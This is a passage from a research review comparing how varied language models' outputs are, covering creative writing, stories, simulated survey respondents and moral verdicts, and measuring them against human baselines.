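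It may also be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on models' replies, and if all models share habits of phrasing, those habits make even replies with different ideas look similar. Shared style adds almost nothing to similarity when the prompts differ (0.111 for pairs of replies from one model, 0.109 for pairs from two), but it could add more within a topic. Neither team had human replies to the same prompts, which would be needed to settle this.

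Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar replies to a prompt, out of 1,250 from 25 models, came from about eight models. If each model's answers formed their own separate cluster, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if it made no difference which model was answering. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people.

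### Metaphors about time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues reduced the embedding vectors of replies to a request for a metaphor about time to two dimensions and plotted them. The plot shows a large group of replies around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". But in the replication by Schaeffer and colleagues, two dimensions kept only 25 to 41% of the variation, and clustering the full vectors consistently gave more than two groups.

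A more direct test is to read what each reply compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new replies from 15 models and had a language model label them. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and more than thirty other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several metaphors. In the original study's replies, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The models produced one dominant image and many rarer ones, so the description of two clusters was wrong.

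The replies were still highly uniform after this correction. Of the 617 that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The effective number of images was 1.86, lower than if the replies had been split evenly between two clusters. If two of these replies were chosen at random, there would be about a 72% chance that both compared time to a river.

The example exaggerates the general pattern, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, including love, travel and the Internet, and answers about time were among the least varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers we can't tell whether the models were less varied than people or had reproduced a human habit.

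The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. Jiang and colleagues describe the two groups as "visually prominent regions" of the plot, and the random pairs as "not a matched baseline". The remaining disagreement on those two points is therefore smaller than the exchange suggests.

### Whether better prompts restore variety

Jiang and colleagues tried to increase variety with min-p sampling, a method that limits the choice of unlikely tokens according to the model's confidence. Even then, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, and they argued that developers would need to train models differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one method is weak evidence about others, particularly since human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p show no gain in diversity.

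Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled a measure of how many independent directions the embedding vectors spread over, from 13.8 to 44.8. Each rewording beat the plain prompt in at least 79.6% of the combinations of topic, measure and level of comparison.

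Those gains are less impressive when measured by the variety of ideas. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the labelling model could classify. But the share of replies it could not classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Differences between models also grew less than the variety within each model, and by one of the three measures they did not grow at all. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the startling metaphors were good.

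Later work provides some evidence that training can also increase diversity. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) rewarded models during training for varying the genre, tone, style and names in their stories. On two model families, this raised diversity measures by more than 9% on average over alternative methods while maintaining the quality of the replies. Providers could both retrain their models and rewrite prompts without users seeing the changes.

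Jiang and colleagues' basic measurement holds up. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within newer models, close to the original figure, and they accept that some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. But they also showed that the random pairs made the convergence look much larger than it is, that the two clusters were an artefact of the plot, and that the failure of min-p did not rule out remedies cheaper than retraining. Neither set of replies could show whether the models are less diverse than people.

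### Comparisons with human writers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, added the missing human answers, but for different prompts. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public dataset in which volunteers had written about three answers to each. They collected 50 replies per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models and measured similarity with the embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used.

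The average similarity was 0.857 between replies from one model, 0.750 between replies from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The other eight pairs involved two very small models whose replies in languages other than English became incoherent.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much the random pairs inflated the effect, though the calculation mixes two sets of prompts. Replies to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11. About 85% of the increase from that level to the models' 0.750 also occurs among people who answer the same prompt, which leaves 15% specific to models. The human figure is also lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between different ideas from models. This fits the suspicion that a shared style raised their reference level,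 but the change of prompts could also explain it.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the models' replies were much longer than the people's, averaging 2,337 characters against 585. For repetition within a single model, Davey and colleagues cut every reply to 500 characters and compared overlapping strings of four characters, which requires no embedding model. The gap between models and people barely changed. They did not run this check on the comparison between different models, so the 0.093 gap there (0.750 versus 0.657) is less certain than the larger gap for a single model.

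Basque was the only language in which different models' replies were less alike than different people's. Replies from the same model were still more alike than people's on average, but by the smallest margin of the 13 languages. The likely reason is that the models write Basque poorly, since garbled text is unlike any other text. Across languages, the margin tended to be larger where a model translated well into the language. If this explanation is right, models that write better Basque will show the same pattern in it as in the other twelve languages.

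D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories that humans and ten language models wrote for the same 44 prompts. The prompts and human stories came from a Reddit forum where amateurs post stories of a few hundred words. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have influenced the other. A judge read a reference story and two candidates and decided which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference, so the comparison needed no similarity threshold.

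Human judges assessed 100 such triplets, two judges for each, and agreed 86% of the time. When the reference came from one model and the candidates came from a second model and a person, the judges chose the second model's story 91% of the time. When a person had written the reference and one of the candidates, the judges still chose the model's story 73% of the time, although this figure is based on only 11 triplets.

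D K and Hatzel extended the comparison to 53,240 triplets with an automatic method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. For most models, a story was more similar to another story by the same model than to one from a different source in 80 to 90% of cases. A human story was more similar to another human story than to a model's story in only 31% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The human stories all had at least 100 upvotes, and readers may have rewarded originality, so people's stories in general might be somewhat less varied than these. However, this selection effect would have to be very strong to explain such a large difference.

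Attempts to increase diversity had little success. D K and Hatzel had models write in turn, showed each one every earlier story and asked for something as different as possible. The stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 noticeably helped only one of the three models they tested, an early version from before preference training. These results, together with the small change in the number of ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues found, suggest that prompts can vary the surface of a text more easily than its content.

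Some of the repetition is visible without measuring similarity. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, generated 20,000 stories from five prompts with four current models, and found that 88.3% of them contained at least one word from a list of 11. The list includes the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. The four models differed little in this. "Serendipity" recurred in much the same way in the one-word census, although there the models were asked for a single word.

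### Similar content in different words

A single similarity score, such as embedding similarity, can hide differences that readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 90 pairs of replies for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, while a method that matched the replies sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings of form.

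Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, from shared wording to the use of lists. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where D_within is the average distance between two replies from one model to the same prompt, D_between is the distance between replies from different models, and D_random is the distance between random pairs from the whole collection. If N is 1, different models are as alike as copies of one model. If it is 0, they are no more alike than random pairs.

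N was highest for embedding similarity, at 0.905, and was 0.805 for the sentence-by-sentence method. It was only 0.341 for one measure of shared wording and about 0.1 for how replies open and close. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

The formula still relies on random pairs from different prompts, the comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. For embeddings, the distance is 0.101 within models, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. The distance between models is 74% greater than the distance within them, but N makes the two look almost equal because the random distance is so large. The ranking of the measures is more informative than any single value. This study also had no human-written answers, so it can show where models are similar but not how unusual that similarity is.

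For the behaviour of deployed systems, content matters more than wording. Two customer-service agents that both refuse a refund have made the same decision, even if they word the apology differently. The distinctive openings and closings therefore do little to prevent many systems from acting alike, though they may make the prose less monotonous for readers.

### Changes from 2023 to 2026

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across 69 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model the Alternative Uses Task for ten objects and the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, with one reply per prompt. All but one model returned usable answers. They sorted the models into nine release periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period.

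The average distance on the Alternative Uses Task fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To prevent providers with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The trend was downward every time for both sets of prompts.

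The direction of the trend is therefore fairly well established for these models, but the decline on everyday prompts is slight, and the earliest periods, which influence the slope most, contain few models. Patel and colleagues also leave checks on reply length to future work. This matters especially for the larger decline, because Wenger and Kenett found that longer answers made models look more alike on the same task.

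Qiu and colleagues found more mixed results in five families of open-weight models, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with the trend that Patel and colleagues found. But the distance in sentence-by-sentence content rose by 9.6%, and 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly between models moved toward greater difference. Within models, 17 of 22 significant changes were toward more repetition. This suggests that each new model is more predictable than its predecessor, but it is unclear whether different companies' models are becoming more alike in anything beyond general theme. The one-word census doesn't resolve this because its trend across releases is weak.

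### Why good answers can form a narrow set

Individual replies can still score well on these tests. In the tests by Wenger and Kenett, models scored slightly higher than people for originality on the Alternative Uses Task and clearly higher on the Divergent Association Task, but lower on Forward Flow. Bellemare-Pepin (2024) compared models with 100,000 people and found that some exceed the average person on the Divergent Association Task. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a wider review, reports that models outscored the average person in most comparisons on such tests, with effect sizes of about 0.5 to 2.6, although the most creative people still do better.

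These scores can coexist with uniformity because each response is scored without comparing it to anyone else's. The Divergent Association Task scores the distances between the ten words in one list. A list with "ocean", "justice" and "fork" does well because those words are far apart, and it would do equally well if every other participant had submitted the same list. Patel and colleagues note that in the published version of the research on 100,000 people, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. Wenger and Kenett scored originality on the Alternative Uses Task as the distance between a use and the object.

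Stories add a second reason. D K and Hatzel suggest that the largest models converge on a "mean" narrative, close to what many people write but without the differences between people. Some simple geometry shows how this could produce their results. Treat each story as a point, and suppose that people's stories scatter independently around a centre with variance σ², while models' stories scatter around the same centre with a smaller variance τ². The average squared distances are then

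- 2σ² between two human stories,
- σ² + τ² between a human story and a model's story,
- 2τ² between two model stories.

With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.2, these are 2, 1.2 and 0.4. On average, a human story is closer to a model's story than to another person's, even though the models' stories vary far less as a group. A judge who saw one story at a time would find nothing strange about the model's story and might well prefer it, since a story near the centre has fewer features that put some readers off.

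The results for different groups of models roughly fit this account. When D K and Hatzel compared people with the large commercial models, counting only the automatic judge's confident judgments, a second human story beat a model's story 7% of the time. The figure was 22% for medium-sized open models and 50% for a family of small models, whose stories resembled one another but not human stories.

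People who take ideas from a model can also produce less varied work. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced stories that were more creative than those of writers who worked alone, but more similar to each other. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it reduced variety across the group.

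## Survey answers compared with those of real respondents

Survey questions are useful for comparing models with people because the answers come from a fixed list, so nobody has to judge whether two texts express the same idea. Pollsters have also already asked large, nationally representative samples the same questions. However, it is difficult to decide whom the model should answer as.

### Two ways to survey a model

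When a researcher asks a model for its own answer, without describing a person it should answer for, any variation across repeated runs comes from sampling. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found zero or near-zero variation when they repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 several nuanced social-science questions. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

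In the other design, one model answers survey questions in the role of many different people. The researcher turns a real survey participant's recorded characteristics into a description ("You are a 45-year-old woman. You are married...") and gives it to the model with a question and its answer options. Repeating this for every participant produces a population of simulated respondents, also known as a silicon sample. Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, and companies now sell such answers as a cheaper alternative to polling.

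A model that always gives the same answer when asked for its own might still vary widely when it plays a thousand different people. Its own answers better indicate what an assistant does by default. Simulated respondents show how much variety different inputs can restore, which also matters because deployed systems have different instructions and customers. But an instruction to play a particular person is an unusually strong push to vary, and few customer-service agents receive one.

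Researchers usually score simulated respondents question by question, either by counting how often the model gives the same answer as the matched person or by comparing the overall distribution of answers with the human one. Some also check whether answers to different questions correlate as they do among people. A simulated population can match the human averages even when its answers vary far too little.

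### How much of the human spread remains

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated the 2,012 people in the Singapore sample of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They described each person to GPT-5.4 using 14 characteristics, such as age, job, religion and ethnicity, and collected 30 sets of answers per person at a temperature of 1. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 asked, on a scale from 1 to 10, how justifiable acts such as tax evasion or divorce are.

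On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 24% of the human one. A question at exactly this average has a variance ratio of about 0.06, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The mean answers matched the human ones much better than the spread did, typically falling within 0.4 human standard deviations of them.

On eight of the 27 questions, the simulated answers had a standard deviation of 0.00. The model rated theft and terrorism as never justifiable for nearly every simulated respondent. Most real people gave the same answer, since their averages were 1.33 and 1.29, but the model left out the minority who didn't. Some of that minority may have misread the scale or answered carelessly, so part of the missing spread may not be real disagreement. Such errors are unlikely to explain the gap on openly contested questions such as the death penalty, where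 the standard deviation was 0.64 among simulated respondents and 2.99 among people. The model came closest to the human spread on homosexuality, with 70% of the standard deviation, or about half of the variance.

Lam and colleagues tested one model and compared it only with people, so their result cannot show whether another company's model would have given the same answers.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much more variety in models' answers to a Taiwanese election survey. They gave three open-weight models five demographic facts about a respondent and the respondent's answers to 28 questions, then asked them to predict the answers to 14 others. On average, the standard deviation of the predicted answers was 0.85 times the human figure for gpt-oss 120B and 0.84 times for Qwen3.5 27B. It was only 0.72 times the human figure for a random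 forest, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees, even though the forest was trained on about 960 respondents from the same survey.

Ku and colleagues conclude that language models are not the only predictors that narrow the range of answers. This is fair, because any method that predicts the likeliest answer from limited information will give too many typical answers. But the relevant comparison is with the human baseline of 1.0, and all three models fell short of it on average. The third model, Gemma3 27B, scored 0.67, less than the random forest. The prompts also included the distribution of the whole population's answers, which gave the models information about how much variety to produce.

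A wider spread of answers also did not mean better predictions. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, answers from gpt-oss and Qwen varied more than people's did (1.24 and 1.12 times the human standard deviation). Yet the three models gave a respondent's exact answer only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues did not measure how often the models agreed with one another.

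Suchecki and Florès examined where the spread in answers comes from. They drew 500 respondents from each of the 28 countries in the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each of these 14,000 people. They then calculated how much of the variance in answers the respondents' descriptions could predict. Dividing this predictable variance by its share of each model's own variance gives the approximate total variance.

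| Variance, with the human total set to 1 | Predictable from the description | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's answers vary about as much in total as people's, but the model exaggerates the differences between descriptions and gives similar answers for people who match the same description, who in fact disagree a great deal. Repeating the questions does not restore the missing variety, since variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variance that the descriptions don't explain. The models' answers to the 15 questions also varied along fewer independent dimensions, by one measure about five, compared with nearly ten for people's answers.

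The studies may disagree so much about total spread partly because they gave models different descriptions of respondents. If a model's variety comes mostly from the description, a more informative description should produce more variety. Lam and colleagues supplied demographic facts, Ku and colleagues added 28 of the person's own answers, and the European descriptions included personal values. However, the studies also used different questions, countries and models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

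### Variety within social groups

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) measured how much answers vary among people with the same characteristics. They used the variation ratio, the share of answers other than the most common one. If 95% of a group choose the same option, the ratio is 0.05.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorized immigration, using questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each model answered as 395 types of people, defined by combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occur in the survey. They then calculated the share of groups with a variation ratio below 0.05, meaning that more than 95% of the group's answers were the same.

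On abortion, 40% of the human groups were this uniform, compared with 80% for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. The two smaller Llama models were close to the human figure, at 40% and 30%. On immigration, the human figure was 30%, while GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models were close to 100%. The smallest Llama model again gave more varied answers but was slightly less accurate.

The similarity between people and the smaller Llama models on abortion may be misleading. Li and colleagues note that the 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary and that the full range of variation ratios shows less variety in all four models than in people. Small group sizes also make the human groups look more uniform than the populations they represent, so the true gap is probably larger. The survey's 6,475 respondents are divided among 395 groups, about 16 per group on average, and a group with one member is always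 unanimous. The agreement rate within human groups on abortion averages 0.70 if every group counts equally, but 0.44 if larger groups count for more.

Li and colleagues suggest that models give the majority answer because training rewards accuracy. Suppose 60% of a group give one answer and 40% another. A model that gives the two answers in these proportions will match a randomly chosen member's answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always gives the majority answer will match it 60% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any number of options.

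The argument works if training rewards matching a single answer. Next-token prediction instead rewards accurate probabilities. If 60% of answers express the majority view and the model gives that view probability q, the expected score 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q) is highest when q = 0.6. The argument therefore seems more plausible for post-training than for pretraining, but Li and colleagues did not compare the two stages.

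### Comparing whole respondents

A simulated population can have the right spread of answers on every question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. For instance, it might have the right number of churchgoers and the right number of supporters of abortion rights, but the wrong number of people who are both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare each respondent's complete set of answers, called an answer profile.

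Suppose four people answer six yes/no questions. Two answer yes to the first five, and the other two answer no. Within each pair, one person answers yes to the last question and the other answers no, so each person differs from the most similar other person on one answer. Suppose also that two generators each produce four simulated respondents.

| | Answer profiles | Respondent coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
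|---|---|---|---|
| People | YYYYYY, YYYYYN, NNNNNN, NNNNNY | – | – |
| Mixing generator | YYYNNN, YYYNNY, NNNYYN, NNNYYY | 2 | 2 |
| Repeating generator | YYYYYY four times | 6 | 0 |

The respondent coverage gap measures how badly the simulated population misses real people. For each person, find the closest simulated respondent and count the answers on which they differ. With the mixing generator, everyone is two answers away from the closest simulated respondent. Dividing by the normal distance of one answer between people gives a gap of 2. With the repeating generator, the person who said no to everything is six answers away, so the gap is 6. (This example uses the largest distance. Kumagae and Kaneko use the 95th percentile, so that a few unusual people do not decide the result.)

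The off-support ratio reverses the comparison and measures how far simulated respondents are from the closest real person. The mixing generator has a ratio of 2 because it produces combinations of answers that no person gave. The repeating generator has a ratio of 0 because it copies one real person exactly. A new sample of people should score about 1 on both measures. The mixing generator would pass any test of single questions, because exactly half of its respondents say yes to each question, as half of the people do.

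Kumagae and Kaneko applied these measures to six models from four companies. They took 100 questions each from the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They divided the participants into groups by characteristics such as sex and age, and had each model simulate 100 members of every group. They compared the models with three statistical generators fitted to the real answers. The first drew each answer independently. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced the correlations between answers to pairs of questions. The third, a latent class model, divided each group into two types of respondent, each with its own distribution of answers to each question.

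| | World Values Survey: coverage gap | World Values Survey: off-support ratio | Election Studies: coverage gap | Election Studies: off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| gpt-5.4-nano, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99–1.01 | 1.35–1.37 | 1.14–1.21 |
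| Gemini Flash-Lite, gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.3-70B | 1.20–1.28 | 0.72–0.84 | 1.28–1.35 | 0.84–0.94 |

All six models matched real people less closely than the generator that drew answers independently did. That generator had an advantage because it used the real answer shares for each group. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answer shares on each question to match the real ones, the models did slightly better than independent answers but still worse than the copula and the latent class model. The models therefore capture some of the ways opinions go together, but less than a fairly simple statistical model fitted to the data does.

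The models had similar coverage gaps for different reasons. Llama, Gemini and Gemma tended to stay close to typical respondents, as the repeating generator did. On the election survey, the other three produced unusual combinations of answers, as the mixing generator did. More variety would not necessarily help these three, because some of their existing variety is the wrong kind.

Generating more respondents did not close the coverage gap either. Three models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on a subset of the World Values Survey groups when they produced 10,000 simulated respondents per group, 100 times as many as the real respondents they were compared with. Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 1.5 moved the gap by at most 0.033. Larger models and more reasoning generally reduced the gap but also shifted answers toward typical profiles. This shift fits Parikh's finding that reasoning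 makes one-word answers more conventional.

These measures compare each model with people, not with other models. Two models that each have a coverage gap of 1.27 could miss the same people or entirely different ones.

### Social emotions

One of the survey studies, *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), did compare models directly. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues gave six models from different companies a questionnaire that 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had already answered. Respondents rated from 1 to 6 how strongly someone would express each of 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Each model answered every question 190 times, playing people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, all date from 2025 or earlier.

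The models used less of the scale than people did. For the US persona, the effective number of ratings averaged 2.8 for models and 4.9 for people. For the Mexican and Chilean personas, models averaged 3.3 and 3.2, and people averaged 5.3 in both cases. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the human answers came from many individuals with different lives, while a model received the same short cultural description every time.

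Bhattacharyya and colleagues then correlated the ratings across personas and emotions. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. When they plotted the distributions of ratings in two dimensions, the models clustered apart from people, except Qwen answering as a Latin American. As in the dispute about metaphors for time, such a plot discards part of the variation, so the correlations are firmer evidence.

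The correlations show that the models differ from people in similar ways. For example, people in the European American group expressed emotions that assert independence, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt. All six models showed the reverse. But the correlations do not show that models are more alike than comparable groups of people, because the comparison includes no correlation between two human samples. Two large random samples from the same population would probably agree very closely on average ratings, even if the individuals in each sample differed greatly.

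### How the method can reverse the result

Most of these studies found low variety in models' answers, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They put questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, to 43 models. The models' answers had systematically higher entropy than people's, meaning they were more spread out, and they depended on order in the prompt (summarised in Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026, *LLMs as survey respondents*).

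Sensitivity to option order can produce high entropy by itself. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options. If the order is fixed, all its answers are the same and the effective number of answers is 1. If the researcher shuffles the options and pools the results, each option gets 25% and the effective number is 4. If 70% of people choose one option, 20% another and 5% each of the last two, their effective number is 2.4. The model is then less varied than people in the first analysis and more varied in the second, although it has no preference among the options in either.

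Shuffling the answer options is still good practice, because it prevents a model's preference for a position from looking like an opinion. But the preference remains, spread across the options. Kumagae and Kaneko shuffled the options of questions that have no natural order, so some of the strange combinations of answers from their simulated respondents could come from a preference for certain positions. A researcher can check for this by asking the same question with the options in several orders and seeing whether the model keeps choosing the same option or the same position.

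Measured diversity also depends on how researchers collect answers. They can sample replies or, as Li and colleagues did, read the probability the model assigns to each option. Reading probabilities takes less computation and doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, but it can overstate how varied a model's answers are when companies run it at a low temperature.

The two methods can also disagree if the model would normally write something before its answer. Suppose 2% of the probability for the first token is split evenly among four option numbers, and 98% falls on openings such as "I think". After the 2% is rescaled to 100%, the four answers look equally likely, but the complete replies might all recommend the same option. Forcing the reply to start with an option number, or with a set phrase followed by the number, can therefore produce a different distribution of answers from the one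 users see.

The form of a question can reverse the direction of an answer as well as change its spread. People in the Latin American group expressed emotions more strongly overall than European Americans. Mistral and Qwen reproduced this difference in their ratings, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi showed the opposite and GPT showed no clear difference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then asked the models to choose which of two people, one from each culture, would express an emotion more strongly. The five models that had shown a clear difference now leaned the other way, though Phi only barely. Gemini chose the Latin American 86% of the time and Qwen 2% of the time.

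When Lam and colleagues asked all their questions in one prompt instead of a few at a time, the standard deviation of the simulated respondents' answers was 23% of the human figure instead of 24%. The low spread in their study is therefore unlikely to come from how they grouped the questions.

### What survey answers reveal about different vendors

Survey studies provide good evidence that an individual model's answers often vary too little when it answers as people described in a prompt, but much less evidence about whether models from different companies give the same answers. A low variance ratio doesn't show that they do, because two models could each give the same answer every time and still differ from each other.

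The study of social emotions is the best evidence that models from different companies resemble each other, since it found that they departed from human answers in the same ways. The abortion question gives weaker evidence of this. When Li and colleagues described a person by zero to three characteristics, both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama model mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the descriptions also included religion, both mostly answered that abortion should be allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. But this is one question and two older models, and Li and colleagues read the probabilities differently for GPT-4 than for the Llama models.

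Models from different vendors also show signs of real differences. In Kumagae and Kaneko's results, both OpenAI models were in the group with higher off-support ratios and both Google models were in the other. This could easily be a coincidence, because a random split of the six models into two groups of three would keep each company's pair together one time in five. The difference is clearer in the forced choices about emotional expression, where Gemini and Qwen gave nearly opposite answers to the same question. A mixture of these two models would give more varied answers to that question than copies of either one.

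A better test would give a large public survey to current models from several companies, with the answer options in several orders, and ask for their own answers. It would then compare the agreement within and between models with the agreement among people. Ballestero and colleagues made this kind of comparison for open questions such as naming a city. The 2026 survey studies described here all gave the models a description of a person or some of that person's answers, so they measure how models imitate people's opinions. The models' default answers may be more alike or less alike than these imitations.

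## Moral, legal and reading judgments

Low diversity matters more in judgments than in choices such as which tree to name, because judgments decide what an AI agent does when considerations conflict. For example, an assistant that drafts a company's reports might discover that a manager has hidden a mistake. It could alert the directors, raise the matter privately or say nothing, depending on how it weighs honesty against loyalty. If thousands of companies use assistants that weigh them the same way, they will all get the same response. These judgments concern particular cases, such as whether an excuse is good enough or which sentences in a document matter, whereas opinion surveys mostly ask about issues in general.

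### Moral verdicts and the reasons for them

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts from people and models on 500 short moral cases. The cases covered five areas, including everyday wrongdoing, fairness, and whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, choosing between two possible verdicts. The most capable ("frontier") models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, from three different companies.

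Two of these frontier models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for two people. With only two possible verdicts, respondents often agree by chance. Machidon and colleagues therefore also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the average share of pairs of respondents who agree on a case, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if respondents chose verdicts at random in their overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.815 for the models and 0.755 for the people, which implies chance agreement of about 52% and 51%, respectively.

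The three models agreed on verdicts slightly more often than the three people did. Three respondents choosing between two verdicts either all agree or split two to one, so the average agreement determines how many cases were unanimous. The models were unanimous on about 87% of the cases and the people on about 82%, a difference of roughly 23 cases. This is barely more than sampling error would explain, and three different models might have given another result.

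Kappa values can also mislead when the agreement expected by chance differs between comparisons. Each frontier model matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89% of the time, less often than the models matched one another. Yet kappa was higher for the human comparison (about 0.85) than between models (0.815). The figures for the human comparison imply chance agreement of only 22%, presumably because the calculation pooled areas whose verdicts have different names.

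The models resembled one another more clearly in the reasons they gave. Some questions let respondents tick several moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. For these, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both ticked by the number ticked by at least one. For the other questions, respondents chose a single reason, and the study measured the share of pairs that chose the same one.

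| Reason given | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason for a fairness verdict | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In one case, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so the reasons are weaker evidence about behaviour than the verdicts. Smaller open-weight models overlapped less than the frontier models on every row, and less than people did on the last two.

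### Cases where people disagree

Correct answers on easy cases probably explain only part of the agreement between models. Figures from Machidon and colleagues allow a rough test, if we treat the majority human verdict as correct. Each frontier model matches that verdict about 88.6% of the time. If the models departed from it independently, two of them would agree in 0.886² + 0.114², or about 80%, of cases, but they actually agreed in 91%. This means two models must depart from the majority together in about 7% of cases. So when one model departs from the human majority, another does too about 61% of the time, compared with 11% if their departures were unrelated.

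Correctness can't explain this residual correlation if the majority verdict is correct. But the majority of three people is an unreliable standard. On cases that split the first three, three new people might also depart from the majority together. Machidon and colleagues did not separate the cases by how much people disagreed, so their data can't rule this out. All three frontier models did depart together on at least one case where the three people were unanimous. In that case, a seller thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck, and the people found this reasonable.

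In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) sorted personal dilemmas by how much people disagreed about them. They took 1,618 dilemmas, with an average of 32 human verdicts each, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Ten models, all now several generations old, judged whether the behaviour was acceptable. Russo and colleagues then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and from models.

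The human and model shares were close when more than 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the shares differed by about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a pool of all ten models. If people split 50/50, a difference of 0.30 means the pool splits 80/20. Two random answers from the pool would agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% for two people. Correctness is a poor explanation for the models' higher agreement here, because half of the people are on each side.

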